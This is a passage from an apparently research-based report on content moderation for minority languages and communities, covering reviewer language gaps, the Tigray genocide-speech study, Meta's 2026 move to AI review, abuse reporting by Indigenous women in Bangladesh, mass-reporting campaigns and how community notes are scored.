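| Global | Meta, X, YouTube | Mostly the same everywhere | Cover their own language, and often English or Spanish posts from other countries | Miss local meanings |
| Local | TikTok, Reddit, ShareChat | Partly adapted to a country or region | Often cover a whole region from one country | Confuse the different rules |
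| Multi-country | JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum | Adapted to each country's laws and culture | Work on content in their own variety of Swahili | Hard to expand |

Under the global approach, reviewers often had to judge posts from regions they knew little about. East African moderators also reviewed posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. One large company did not hire moderators who spoke Indigenous languages such as Quechua until a few years ago, and its Quechua moderators also had to review Spanish posts from across South America. A company representative said that in some cases software translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

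In the Tamil case, moderators reviewed English translations without being told the original language. This is worse than knowingly using a poor translation, because a reviewer who thinks a post was written in English has no reason to wonder whether an odd phrase was an insult in Tamil.

TikTok's local approach had different problems. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it from Tunisia. One moderator had instructions to measure how many centimetres of cleavage were visible. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but Tanzanians could not. Moderators said they often forgot which rules applied where, and some couldn't remember the details during their interviews.

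Having local rules did not ensure that reviewers were local. Under both approaches, companies assumed that anyone who spoke a language could moderate all its varieties. A Tunisian might receive posts from the Gulf, whose dialect and context he knew less well. Outsourcing firms in Kenya hired few Tanzanians because foreign staff needed visas, so Kenyans judged most of the Swahili content. A few Quechua speakers had to cover varieties that differ greatly and have no standard spelling.

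JamiiForums avoids some of this by matching moderators to the variety they speak and relying mainly on people instead of software. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but give no error rates for any of the three approaches. The forum has only three million users, but a larger platform could copy part of its method. Such a platform usually knows which country an account is in, so it could send Tanzanian posts to Tanzanian reviewers without detecting a dialect. It would still have to hire those reviewers. Following national law would also do little for groups that the law targets, such as gay people in Nigeria.

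The share of survey respondents who said a platform had removed or restricted their content ranged from 22% among Swahili users to 58% among Tamil users. Local digital rights groups and other partners distributed the survey, so it probably reached more politically active people than a random sample would have. The answers also can't show which removals or restrictions were mistakes.

Some Quechua speakers told the researchers that they avoided moderation by posting in Quechua instead of Spanish. This gives them more freedom, but people who abuse them in Quechua can avoid moderation the same way. Former moderators confirmed that harmful Quechua posts stayed up because the rules, which they received in Spanish, had no equivalent for the words used.

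### What reviewers need besides the language

Even native speakers can miss an attack if they don't know how people are using a phrase at the time. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities studied this using posts about the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, during which social media helped incite ethnic killings. DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* lists their main questions, which include what expertise moderators need beyond language, why experts disagree and how best to resolve this.

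*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which seven people with close knowledge of the conflict, among them journalists, activists and a former moderator, labelled 340 posts from X over four months. The researchers collected 5.5 million posts by keyword and wrote a codebook based on X's policies. Each participant received 55 posts a week, to keep the work under an hour, and the group met to discuss posts they disagreed on.

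One post said, in Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches". According to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, recognising this as a call for genocide required knowing that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. One participant, who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout, did not recognise the phrase. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts throughout the war, identified it quickly. Someone from the targeted region could therefore miss the meaning if they had not followed what people were posting.

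Some words also mean different things to neighbouring groups. Nuredin Ali, one of the researchers, gives the example of "Woyane" in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (2026). In Tigrinya it means "revolutionary", but Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. During the war, the government and its allies often used the Amharic form to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. A moderator who read it only as the name of a party might leave up an attack on an ethnic group, since parties may get less protection than ethnic groups.

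The experts initially disagreed on 71% of the posts, and on 40% after five discussion meetings. The initial rate may exaggerate how much they differed. If all seven judged every post and a single dissenter counted as disagreement, the rate would be about 71% even if each expert chose the usual label 84% of the time. Practice with the codebook may also have helped lower the rate. But the experts still disagreed on 40% of the posts after months of work, so a platform shouldn't treat one reviewer's decision on such material as reliable.

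Of the labels that the group agreed on after discussion, 51% differed from those that a simple majority vote would have produced. Sometimes one person who knew the context persuaded all the others. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since a confident speaker can also persuade people of something false. In the "cockroaches" case, though, the person who recognised the phrase had information that the others lacked, and a vote would have given that information no extra weight.

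The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators who had worked on African content through an outsourcing company. The company mostly tested applicants' language skills and their knowledge of public figures and current events, much of which anyone could look up. It settled disagreements by majority vote, so the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right. Adding reviewers to each post, as in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, helps with careless mistakes, but not when only a minority of the panel has the knowledge needed to judge the post.

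Working conditions make such mistakes more likely. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or risk losing pay. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item, which is little time to watch a video, notice that the speech and the caption are in different languages, and re-route it. Training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages.

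The researchers found that penalties for low accuracy scores discouraged people with local knowledge from raising disagreements. For example, a moderator might recognise "Clean the cockroaches" as hate speech but expect her colleagues to mark it as harmless. Reporting it correctly could then lower her score.

A platform could not hold a meeting about every post, but it could hold meetings about a small set of difficult ones and use the results to update slur lists, reviewers' instructions and training data for filters. An hour spent discussing the meaning of "Woyane" could then improve thousands of later decisions.

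### How many reviewers there are

Companies publish little about how many reviewers they have for each language of the Global South. Ali recommends that they publish detailed annual reports like those EU law already requires of them. The most useful figures are X's from late 2023, which Tonneau and colleagues used in their simulation.

The available numbers for Meta mostly concern which languages have any support at all. allAfrica reports that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's roughly 100 languages, according to internal documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In the Nigerian case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it had "a few" Igbo speakers, who handled only escalated cases.

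Elswah and colleagues cite the outsourcing company Concentrix, which says that more than 15,000 outsourced moderators review about 3 million Facebook posts a day. That would be at most 200 posts each, far fewer than the 700 to 1,000 that moderators described. Days off and repeated reviews of the same post could explain some of the difference, but the total is best treated as a rough guide. It also doesn't show how many of these moderators read Tamil or Swahili.

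### The 2026 cuts

Meta's goal is for AI to do 90% of certain review work, but some coverage made this sound like a plan to dismiss 90% of reviewers. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) refers to staff, whereas The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, refers to workload.

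The difference matters because the posts left for people are likely to be the hardest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 posts take a reviewer 20 seconds each and the other 100 take three minutes each, so that each group takes five hours. Automating the 900 easy posts would remove 90% of the reviews but only half the work time. If Meta also cut its reviewers by 90%, those remaining would have to review the difficult posts five times as fast.

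Meta employees told the Guardian that job cuts have already affected moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage from the newspaper's November 25 report in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré misreports the larger cut, writing that teams still had two thirds of their staff. The employees' accounts do not show how many reviewers Meta has lost overall or which languages those reviewers covered.

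*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered. This 60% figure is also in circulation, but it does not describe moderators specifically.

AI review could have prevented the Nigerian failure. A model that understood spoken Igbo could have checked the video against every rule at once, without anyone having to route the video by language. It could also examine a post more thoroughly than a moderator who has half a minute to review it. But a model would need up-to-date local knowledge to recognise "Clean the cockroaches", and someone would have to notice when it lacked that knowledge.

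Losing specialists could therefore do damage out of proportion to the number of jobs cut. Harrison Dupré reports that one Meta employee told the Guardian about trying to contact certain teams over a problem and finding that they no longer existed. Three routine reviews had left the Nigerian video up, and Meta corrected the mistake only after the Board pointed it out. If Meta has also cut the few Igbo speakers who handle escalated cases, a similar video might stay up even after an outsider alerts the company.

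## Handling reports from the people who are targeted

Even a well-informed reviewer can only judge posts that reach the review queue. Meta now relies more on user reports, so whether a post gets there often depends on the person it attacks reporting it.

A report goes through six steps and can fail at any of them:

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees the abuse and recognises it | The target never sees the post, and other readers don't know the slur |
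| Choosing a category | The user finds an option that fits | The abuse fits none of the options, or several |
| Filing | The user completes the report | She is afraid or ashamed, or faces too many comments to report |
| Queueing | Software ranks the report for review | Software closes the report or ranks it too low for anyone to read |
| Decision | A reviewer or a model applies the right rule | The reviewer or model doesn't know what the word means |
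| Notice | The platform tells the user the result | The notice gives no useful reason, and she stops reporting |

Moderate losses at each step compound. If 70% of justified complaints survived each of the first five steps (an invented rate), only 17% would end in the right decision. A company that checked only its reviewers' decisions would find the 70% success rate at that step and miss the losses at the others.

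### What users in Bangladesh described

Sultana and colleagues studied these steps from the users' side. In March and April 2024 they interviewed 17 women and one man in Bangladesh. Nine participants were Bengali and nine were Indigenous (five Chakma, two Garo and two Tripura). The researchers interviewed Bengali women too, to help separate what Indigenous women face from what women in general face.

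All participants were between 18 and 28, and the researchers recruited most of them at a university or through social connections there. Older women, and women with less schooling, may well find reporting harder. The sample included only one man, so the study can't show how Indigenous women's experiences differ from Indigenous men's. All five researchers are Bengali, which may have affected what Indigenous participants chose to tell them.

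Some of the abuse was easy to recognise. A Tripura woman said that a Chakma woman she knew had received comments such as "ching chong" on her Facebook page, and that Chakma celebrities always got racist comments. Other messages contained no insult. A stranger sent the same Tripura woman a friend request saying that he was interested in Chakma, and she said her friends and sisters had this problem all the time. The man apparently didn't care which ethnic group she belonged to. A reviewer who saw only his request would probably find no violation, since it is harassment partly because so many men send the same thing.

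The most extreme example was a rumour of cannibalism. After a few Indigenous men kidnapped and murdered a Bengali college student, false stories and videos claimed that the killer had cooked and eaten the victim. They portrayed the Indigenous peoples of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, in south-eastern Bangladesh, as cannibals. One viral image carried a Bengali rhyme saying that bones never become flesh and "upajati" never become friends. "Upajati", literally "sub-nation", is a derogatory word for Indigenous peoples. Another Tripura participant said friends joked to her, "You guys eat human flesh."

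The rumour is awkward to report because it combines a real murder, a false story about it and an attack on whole peoples. A user could reasonably report it as false information, violence or hate speech. The rhyme doesn't mention the murder, so a reviewer who hadn't heard the rumour could miss the connection. Many people would hesitate to report the jokes because they came from friends.

Participants found the available categories too narrow. A Bengali woman who had filed several reports said bullying was on the list, but that she wanted more specific options and space to explain her reasons. The Chakma man wanted users to be able to add their own categories.

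The category a user picks when reporting can matter because platforms use it to sort reports. According to Meta's *false news* page, the company asks people what is wrong so it can send the report to the right place. Its automated routing takes account of reviewers' subject expertise as well as their languages, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta does not explain there what happens when a user picks the wrong category.

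People can easily name the wrong rule when they report a post, as a British case shows. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and another person reported it as bullying and harassment. The Board decided that the video did not break that policy, which gives public figures less protection, but a majority found that it broke the hateful conduct policy by accusing refugees as a group of sexual crimes. A platform can avoid penalising users for this mistake by checking each reported post against all its rules.

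Group attacks make reporting even slower. A Bengali participant described how five or six men start commenting on a woman's post, one after another. The woman replies, then sends her friends the men's account names so they can report them too. The men's friends join in, and she gives up because reporting them all takes too long. If six men each comment every two minutes, three new comments appear every minute, so a woman who needs a minute for each report falls two comments further behind every minute.

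To protect themselves, many participants locked their profiles, ignored friend requests from strangers and avoided subjects that might provoke hate, even when they would have liked to run a public page. A Garo woman said she never posted anything that could trigger it. She had seen a Bengali friend suggest public holidays for Indigenous festivals, then delete the post after someone commented that minorities should not get them. Another Garo woman had accused the army in a post about the rape of an Indigenous woman in 2012, though she said she still didn't know what had happened. Commenters suggested that the victim had done it for money.

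These responses reduce the number of reports without reducing hostility. A woman who locks her profile gets less abuse to report, and someone who deletes a post usually removes the comments with it. A fall in reports from Chakma users could therefore mean that moderation has improved or that those users have stopped posting.

### The idea of "usership"

Sultana and colleagues organise these experiences with a concept they call "usership", modelled on citizenship. It has four parts, adapted from earlier work on the politics of citizenship:

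- **Legal status** comes from joining the platform and from the local laws that apply to the user.
- **Membership** means that other users accept her as part of the community.
- **Rights** include being able to speak, protest and do business there.
- **Participation** means taking part in running the platform, for instance by reporting.

A user can have some of these without the others. For example, a YouTuber who can't earn money from videos but can appeal the decision has participation without full rights. The Chakma woman in the running example has an account, so the platform recognises her as a user. But the stranger's comment treats her as an outsider, and she may have to stay quiet to avoid more comments like it. She can also report comments, but this gives her little influence if nobody acts on her reports.

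The concept is useful because it treats silence as something a platform can cause. Some of the women interviewed had stopped reporting because their earlier attempts had achieved nothing, but a company might conclude from low reporting rates that minority women are indifferent or untroubled.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited. Citizenship is fairly fixed, whereas people can use several accounts, stay anonymous or move to another platform. States are at least supposed to balance their citizens' interests, while platforms are companies that pursue profit.

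The analogy also makes reporting a responsibility of good users, which suits a company that wants them to do more of the work. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, found a more ambivalent view in interviews with 25 people who had reported content, most of them from marginalised groups. They felt strongly that platforms must offer reporting, but their accounts also raised the question of how much of this labour users should have to do. The idea of usership doesn't resolve that question or provide a way to measure whether a user's participation has any effect. A company could measure that effect by comparing how often reports from different groups lead to a human review or a removal.

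### Is one report enough?

The Tripura woman who described the "ching chong" comments liked to report abuse, but believed Facebook never deletes an account over one report. Facebook had taken no action on her latest report. She said this discouraged minority women from reporting at all. Sultana and colleagues accept her explanation and argue that requiring many reports is unfair to Indigenous women, who have fewer people to support them.

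Instagram, which Meta also owns, states that the number of times a post is reported "doesn't determine whether or not it's removed". Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that automation helps the company act on identical reports, so that reviewers don't have to examine the same thing repeatedly. The Nigerian video, which stayed up for months despite 112 reports, also suggests that many reports alone aren't enough to get a post removed.

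The participant's experience is compatible with these statements. She was talking about accounts, and deleting an account is a much heavier penalty than removing a comment. Facebook may also have rejected her report because a reviewer or a filter misjudged it. If Facebook doesn't give the reason in its notice, a user has to guess, and "not enough people complained" is a natural guess. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that users didn't fully understand the process because it wasn't open enough.

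Instagram's statement covers only removal, so the number of reports could still affect how soon someone reviews a post. Meta does not list that number among the factors it uses to rank posts for review, but several reports might well raise the estimated likelihood of a violation, which is one of those factors. Meta could settle the question by publishing how long posts wait for review after one, ten and a hundred reports.

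Reports also carry less weight in Meta's review queue now. Meta says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on content that people had reported, and too much of it was minor or clearly harmless. The company now ranks reported posts together with those its software detects. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means accurate reports compete with more posts for review.

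EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* notes that Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is confident they break no rule. A model that fails to recognize the anti-Chakma slur could wrongly take out a post containing it. Ten reports of that post might then have no more effect than one.

In the British case, Meta's systems did not prioritise the video for human review after either report. Both users appealed, and again no person looked at it. The Oversight Board ordered its removal ten months after it was posted. The reports and appeals got no human review even though the video was in English and one of the users was the elected politician it impersonated, so a Chakma user has little reason to expect better treatment.

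### Twelve reports or 490

Suppose that 2,000 people see a slur and that 2% of them, or 40 people, belong to the group it targets. If a quarter of those 40 report it, along with 0.1% of the other 1,960, the slur gets about 12 reports. At the same reporting rates, a slur against the majority would get about 490.

If a platform removed posts after 50 reports, only the slur against the majority would be removed. If the number of reports affected only how soon a post was reviewed, the slur against the minority would wait longer. If one report were enough to trigger a review and further reports made no difference, both slurs would get the same review.

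But a comment with a small audience may get no reports. If 100 people see a slur against the minority and only two of them belong to it, the same rates give a 51% chance that nobody reports it, assuming people decide independently. For a slur against the majority, that chance is practically zero. Treating every report equally therefore doesn't protect the two groups equally.

The size of the gap depends mainly on how many people outside the targeted group report the slur. The table keeps the targeted group's rate at 25%:

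| Share of other viewers who report | Reports of slur against the minority | Reports of slur against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 490 |
| 5% | 108 | 492 |
| 20% | 402 | 498 |

Experiments in the United States came closest to the last row. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five online experiments with about 1,600 participants, who read mock comments under a news story and flagged any they would normally report. In each experiment, half the comments were abusive and half were mildly critical. Each comment targeted one side of a dispute over political parties, vaccines, climate change or abortion, and each participant belonged to one of the two sides. In four experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side, and in the fifth they saw comments about both.

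Participants flagged 47–60% of the abuse and less than 4% of the criticism. They were modestly more likely to flag abuse of their own side. The difference was largest in the first of two experiments on misogynistic abuse of women who supported or opposed abortion rights, where participants flagged 65.4% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7% of that aimed at the other.

Enock and colleagues report that people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side. Those figures compare odds, the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging. The 63% comes from flagging rates of 65.4% and 53.7%, which correspond to odds of 1.89 and 1.16. In terms of the rates themselves, participants flagged abuse aimed at their own side 7% to 22% more often.

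This bias is far smaller than in the 2,000-viewer example, where members of the targeted group are 250 times as likely to report as other people. However, the experiments made it easy to report abuse of the other side. Participants were paid, had instructions to flag offensive comments, and read obvious abuse, such as calls to hang a party's supporters, which they could understand without knowing a minority's language or history. The groups were also defined by opinion rather than ethnicity. Many Bengali viewers might scroll past an anti-Chakma slur without recognising it, so the real reporting rate probably lies between the first row and the last.

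The example suggests that most extra reports could come from viewers outside the targeted group. If all 40 targeted viewers reported the slur, the total would rise only from 12 to 42. If 5% of the others reported it, the total would rise to 108, even if the targeted group reported no more than before. A platform could help these other viewers by explaining common local slurs in its reporting menu.

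Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both groups under attack may reduce bias in reporting. In their experiments, participants who saw abuse of both sides in the same set of comments flagged 60.4% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 56.6% of the abuse aimed at the other. If they are right, that would be a reason to train volunteers on abuse of many different groups.

### Why people don't report

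Many users rarely report anything. Enock and colleagues cite a British survey in which 86% of social media users knew they could report content, and 60% of those, or about half of all users, had done so at least once. In 2023, according to the regulator Ofcom, only 20% of internet users in Britain had reported the last harmful content they saw.

These figures cover British users in general, and the rate could be higher or lower among Indigenous women in Bangladesh. Women under attack have more reason to report than someone who comes across a hateful post, but they may also have more to fear. Interviews can't establish a rate, but they show some of the reasons women stay silent.

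Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of these reasons in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, a study by a largely different team. They held interviews in Bengali with 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals and homemakers, about deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI).

One participant, whom the researchers call Riya, was a 23-year-old university student in Rajshahi who was active in several student organisations. Some of her peers put her face on sexually explicit images, which spread to her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to leave university. Riya wanted legal help but did not think the police could find the culprits. She also feared that a complaint would attract media attention and provoke retaliation.

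Shame kept other women silent even about images that everybody might know were fake. One participant said people would immediately assume the girl in a viral deepfake was "bad", but would excuse a boy. Another could not imagine discussing such images with her parents, because the subject was taboo. Reporting is harder for a woman who has to hide the abuse from the people she would normally ask for help.

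Participants also expected little from the authorities. One said that police officers blame a woman for a fake video of her and sometimes ask why she shared her photos. Most did not know which laws applied, and many concluded that staying silent was safer than reporting.

Speech laws can add to this distrust. Sultana and colleagues, drawing on earlier research rather than the interviews, note that critics had accused Bangladesh's Digital Security Act and an earlier law of leading to disproportionate prosecution of minority users. Bangladesh replaced the act in 2023, but this history gives a Chakma woman reason to worry that if she complains to the police, they could question her about her own posts.

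The deepfake interviews are mainly about police and families, so they are only indirect evidence about reporting to platforms. A report to Facebook is confidential, and the woman doesn't have to face an officer who blames her. She may still have to look at the images again and describe them to a company she doesn't trust. Zhang and colleagues found that privacy and mental effort worried even people who had reported content before. Because they interviewed only such people, the study provides little evidence about people who never report.

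Confidentiality is also weaker in a small community. If a classmate's comment disappears from under the Chakma woman's photo, he can easily guess who reported it. A platform could reduce this risk by hiding reported comments from other viewers during review while leaving them visible to the person who wrote them. This approach would need safeguards, since anyone could then hide a lawful comment by reporting it.

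### Shorter forms and more context

Meta's changes in the EU are the clearest recent example of a company simplifying its reporting process. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content. The Commission criticised unnecessary steps and designs that could be "confusing and dissuading" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*).

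On November 30, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced that Meta's promised changes were now legally binding. Meta has four months to introduce them. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will fill in some details automatically and offer common categories so people don't have to write a legal explanation. It will also drop messages suggesting they consult a lawyer first.

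These commitments protect only users in the EU, so they don't cover the Chakma woman, although Meta could offer similar forms elsewhere once it has built them. The forms also cover illegal content, which is not the same as content that breaks Meta's rules. Nobody yet knows whether the forms will lead to more justified reports or better decisions.

The commitments include a text box and up to three attachments for users who challenge the removal or demotion of their posts. The Bengali participant wanted something similar for people reporting abuse. The Chakma woman could explain in one sentence that the word is a slur, how people normally spell it and why a translation might look harmless. Her explanation would help a reviewer who can't read the comment, and a language model could use it too. The box should be optional because a compulsory explanation would deter people who find writing difficult.

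*Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes a reporting form run by Women, Action & the Media (WAM!), a US nonprofit. The form offered eight categories of harassment, the last being "Other", with a text box. Many people used the box to describe abuse missing from the list, including stalking, encouragement of suicide and attempts to incite others to harass someone. Others explained that their case belonged in several categories. The form also asked when the harassment began, how often the person had reported it to Twitter and whether they feared for their safety, none of which a reviewer could learn from a single tweet.

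Bundled reports would address group attacks more directly by letting a woman submit, for example, 30 comments from six accounts as one case. The reviewer would see that several men had commented within minutes of each other, and that comments that look merely rude on their own are part of a campaign. Evidence on how much this improves decisions is scarce, so a platform should first compare bundled and separate reports of the same attacks. It would also have to stop attackers from using bundles to file false mass reports.

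Reports of deepfakes may need faster handling, because an image can do most of its damage in the first few hours. *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* (Moon, 2026) reports that the Board suggested ways to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes. In September 2026 the Board also asked Meta to prioritise reported AI content, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026). Priority in the queue would help Riya more than a better-worded form, but she would still have to report the images herself or find someone to do it for her.

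### Reporting through a trusted partner

Some platforms let chosen organisations, which Meta calls trusted partners, report abuse on other people's behalf. These organisations can explain the local context and contact the company directly, so a woman doesn't have to make the case alone. Sultana, Saha and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a related idea in which a third party vouches that content is fake and the victim doesn't have to identify herself publicly.

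WAM! let people report harassment of themselves or someone else through a form, and its staff checked each report before deciding whether to send it to Twitter. In three weeks in November 2014, they assessed 811 reports and passed on 161. Twitter acted on about 55% of these, suspending 70 accounts, issuing 18 warnings and deleting one account.

That is a fairly high rate, but WAM! had passed on only a fifth of the reports, presumably the stronger ones. It is hard to say how much the channel helped without knowing how Twitter would have treated the same cases as ordinary reports. Trolls also sent some of the reports, so the nonprofit had to do screening that Twitter would otherwise have had to do.

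Besides forwarding individual complaints, a trusted partner for the Chakma could explain the slur to Meta once, list its spellings in both scripts and ask the company to search for other comments that use it. Meta would have to choose an organisation that Chakma women trust, and they might not trust a large Bengali charity in Dhaka. Meta should also pay for the work, since a small community has few people who can do it and the company would benefit from their expertise.

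Partners still depend on someone at Meta to answer their reports. It would be useful to measure how long partners wait for a decision and how often Meta acts, by country and language. If Chakma partners waited weeks for replies that partners in Europe got in a day, the programme would have reproduced the inequality it was meant to reduce.

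## Keeping majorities from controlling crowd moderation

Trusted partners do only a small part of crowd moderation. Ordinary users do most of it by reporting posts, running groups and rating community notes. In each role, large groups can outvote or outnumber small ones, and some have done so on purpose.

There are still good reasons to involve users. A Chakma reader can recognise a slur that is missing from Meta's list, and many Kenyans could have told Meta that "tugeges" no longer meant only Kikuyu voters. Crowds are also large and cheap, whereas the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues needed about 21,700 paid positions for eight languages. People may accept a decision more readily from members of their own community than from a company in California.

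But these advantages depend on who takes part. If only 2% of the crowd knows what a slur means, their knowledge has little influence on the outcome, and a decision that seems legitimate to most Bengalis may not seem so to a Chakma. Sultana and colleagues distinguish committed participants from "opportunistic" users, who help with moderation only when it serves their own interests. They class the men who gang up on a woman's posts as opportunistic, but both groups can use a reporting button.

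### How mass reporting works

The simplest form of mass reporting exploits rules that automatically hide a post or restrict an account after a certain number of complaints. Attackers only need enough accounts to reach that number. Instagram denies that the number of reports decides whether it removes a post, but mass reporting can work without an automatic limit.

Suppose a Chakma woman posts a lawful complaint about the army, and each review has a 5% chance of removing it by mistake. If 20 people report the post and each report gets its own review, the chance that at least one reviewer removes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 reports, it is 92%. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the real risk would grow more slowly with each report. But many reports at once can make reviewers hurry, which raises the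 error rate.

Platforms can reduce this risk by merging identical reports, as Facebook does, so that one decision covers them all. Attackers can respond by reporting different posts. At the same error rate, complaints about 200 of the woman's posts would lead to about ten wrongful removals, and she could lose her account on a platform that penalises repeated violations.

Meta has documented two such campaigns in Southeast Asia. In December 2021 it announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some members also created fake accounts posing as their targets, then reported the real accounts as impostors. In August 2022 Meta removed an Indonesian network that had mainly reported Wahhabi Muslims, followers of a strict religious movement, for supposed violations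 that included hate speech and terrorism. The Indonesian network thus used hate speech rules, which are meant to protect religious groups, to silence a religious group. Because Meta caught both campaigns, they do not show how often others succeed.

The evidence on women in the Global South is more indirect. After conservative users reported the Bangladeshi page with feminist posts, Facebook penalised its administrators, but nobody has shown that those users coordinated. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) cites earlier research on sex workers and LGBTQ+ people who were harassed through targeted reporting campaigns. Its own survey covered 627 TikTok users in Britain.

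Ungless and her co-authors also describe a way for hostile users to limit a person's audience without getting anything removed. Recommendation software may learn to show fewer posts by LGBTQ+ creators because similar posts drew many negative reactions. A hostile majority could reduce Chakma creators' audiences in the same way by reacting negatively to their posts. The creators would have nothing to appeal, because no moderator would have made a decision.

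Meta forbids mass reporting and can remove the accounts involved, but it first has to recognise that the reports are coordinated. Real people who agree in a private chat to report the same woman leave fewer technical traces than fake accounts do, and they may look much like many strangers who are each sincerely offended.

People under attack also report together. Women in Bangladesh described sending their attackers' account names to friends so that the friends could report them too. Such reports resemble mass reporting in timing and number, so a platform should check whether the complaints were true before punishing anyone for filing them together. One woman interviewed by Sultana and colleagues said that calling in friends often ends in a conflict between two groups, with no chance of better relations afterwards.

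### Policing identity on Bengali Quora

Volunteer moderators have more power than people who file reports because they can delete posts and ban members themselves, and they bring their own views to the job. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation in conflicts between unequal sides, cites earlier research showing that identity-related factors can influence how moderators interpret users' behaviour. Bias can also emerge when accounts of events are ambiguous or policies are unclear.

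The question-and-answer site Quora has a Bengali version that brings together Bangladeshis and Indians, Muslims and Hindus. *"Jol" or "Pani"?* (Das, Østerlund and Semaan, 2021) is a qualitative study of how the site's governance affected these users, who share a language but differ in religion and nationality.

Hindus and Indian Bengalis more often call water "jol", while Muslims and Bangladeshis more often call it "pani". Someone who asks how to purify water can therefore unintentionally reveal their religion or nationality. In their later audit of sentiment tools, Das and colleagues compare the tools' bias toward one community's vocabulary to the moderation bias found in the Quora study.

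Minority users faced central surveillance by moderators and collective surveillance by majority users. They monitored their own behaviour in response, so closely that Sultana and colleagues, summarising the study, write that these users "self-imprison".

Removal figures don't capture this self-policing. If 50 Hindus decide not to write about a Hindu festival after moderators remove five answers about it, the removal log has only five entries.

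The moderators' anonymity added to the distrust. Das and colleagues mention earlier research in which Bangladeshi and Indian Bengalis each suspected that moderation favoured the other side. Both groups could be right about different topics but not about the same decisions, so their suspicions are better evidence of distrust than of which side the moderators actually favoured. Distrust can still do damage, because people who expect unfair treatment may avoid serious discussion or leave.

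It is uncertain how far the Quora findings apply to volunteers elsewhere. Members of a Facebook group can usually see who the administrators are, which makes favouritism easier to spot but also exposes a minority administrator to retaliation.

Users also police themselves outside Quora. Rifat, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Politics of Fear and the Experience of Bangladeshi Religious Minority Communities*, spent six months interviewing Hindu, Buddhist and Indigenous people in Bangladesh. They found that users kept changing how they used social media according to what they feared might happen next. Majority groups and social institutions were among the sources of that fear. Fairer moderation could remove only part of it, since a user may be more afraid of their neighbours than of losing a post.

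*BTPD* (2025), which describes a collection of Bengali political discussions, cites research that found Bengali Quora also helped Bengalis from different regions build relationships and discuss politics. Separating the communities would put some of these benefits at risk. A group run by and for the Chakma might moderate itself well, but it could not control rumours about the Chakma in Bengali groups.

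### How community notes choose what to publish

X designed community notes to avoid simple majority rule, and Meta started its own version from X's published algorithm. The basic model predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of 1 means "helpful", 0 means "not helpful", and 0.5 is for answers in between. The overall mean is the average of all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generously a person tends to rate. The two factors place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement among raters, which in the United States largely follows party politics. The software estimates all the values together by finding those that best predict the actual ratings, without being told anyone's politics.

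The note intercept measures how helpful raters find a note after the model accounts for how generously they rate and which side they are on. X's basic rule is to publish a note if its intercept reaches about 0.40.

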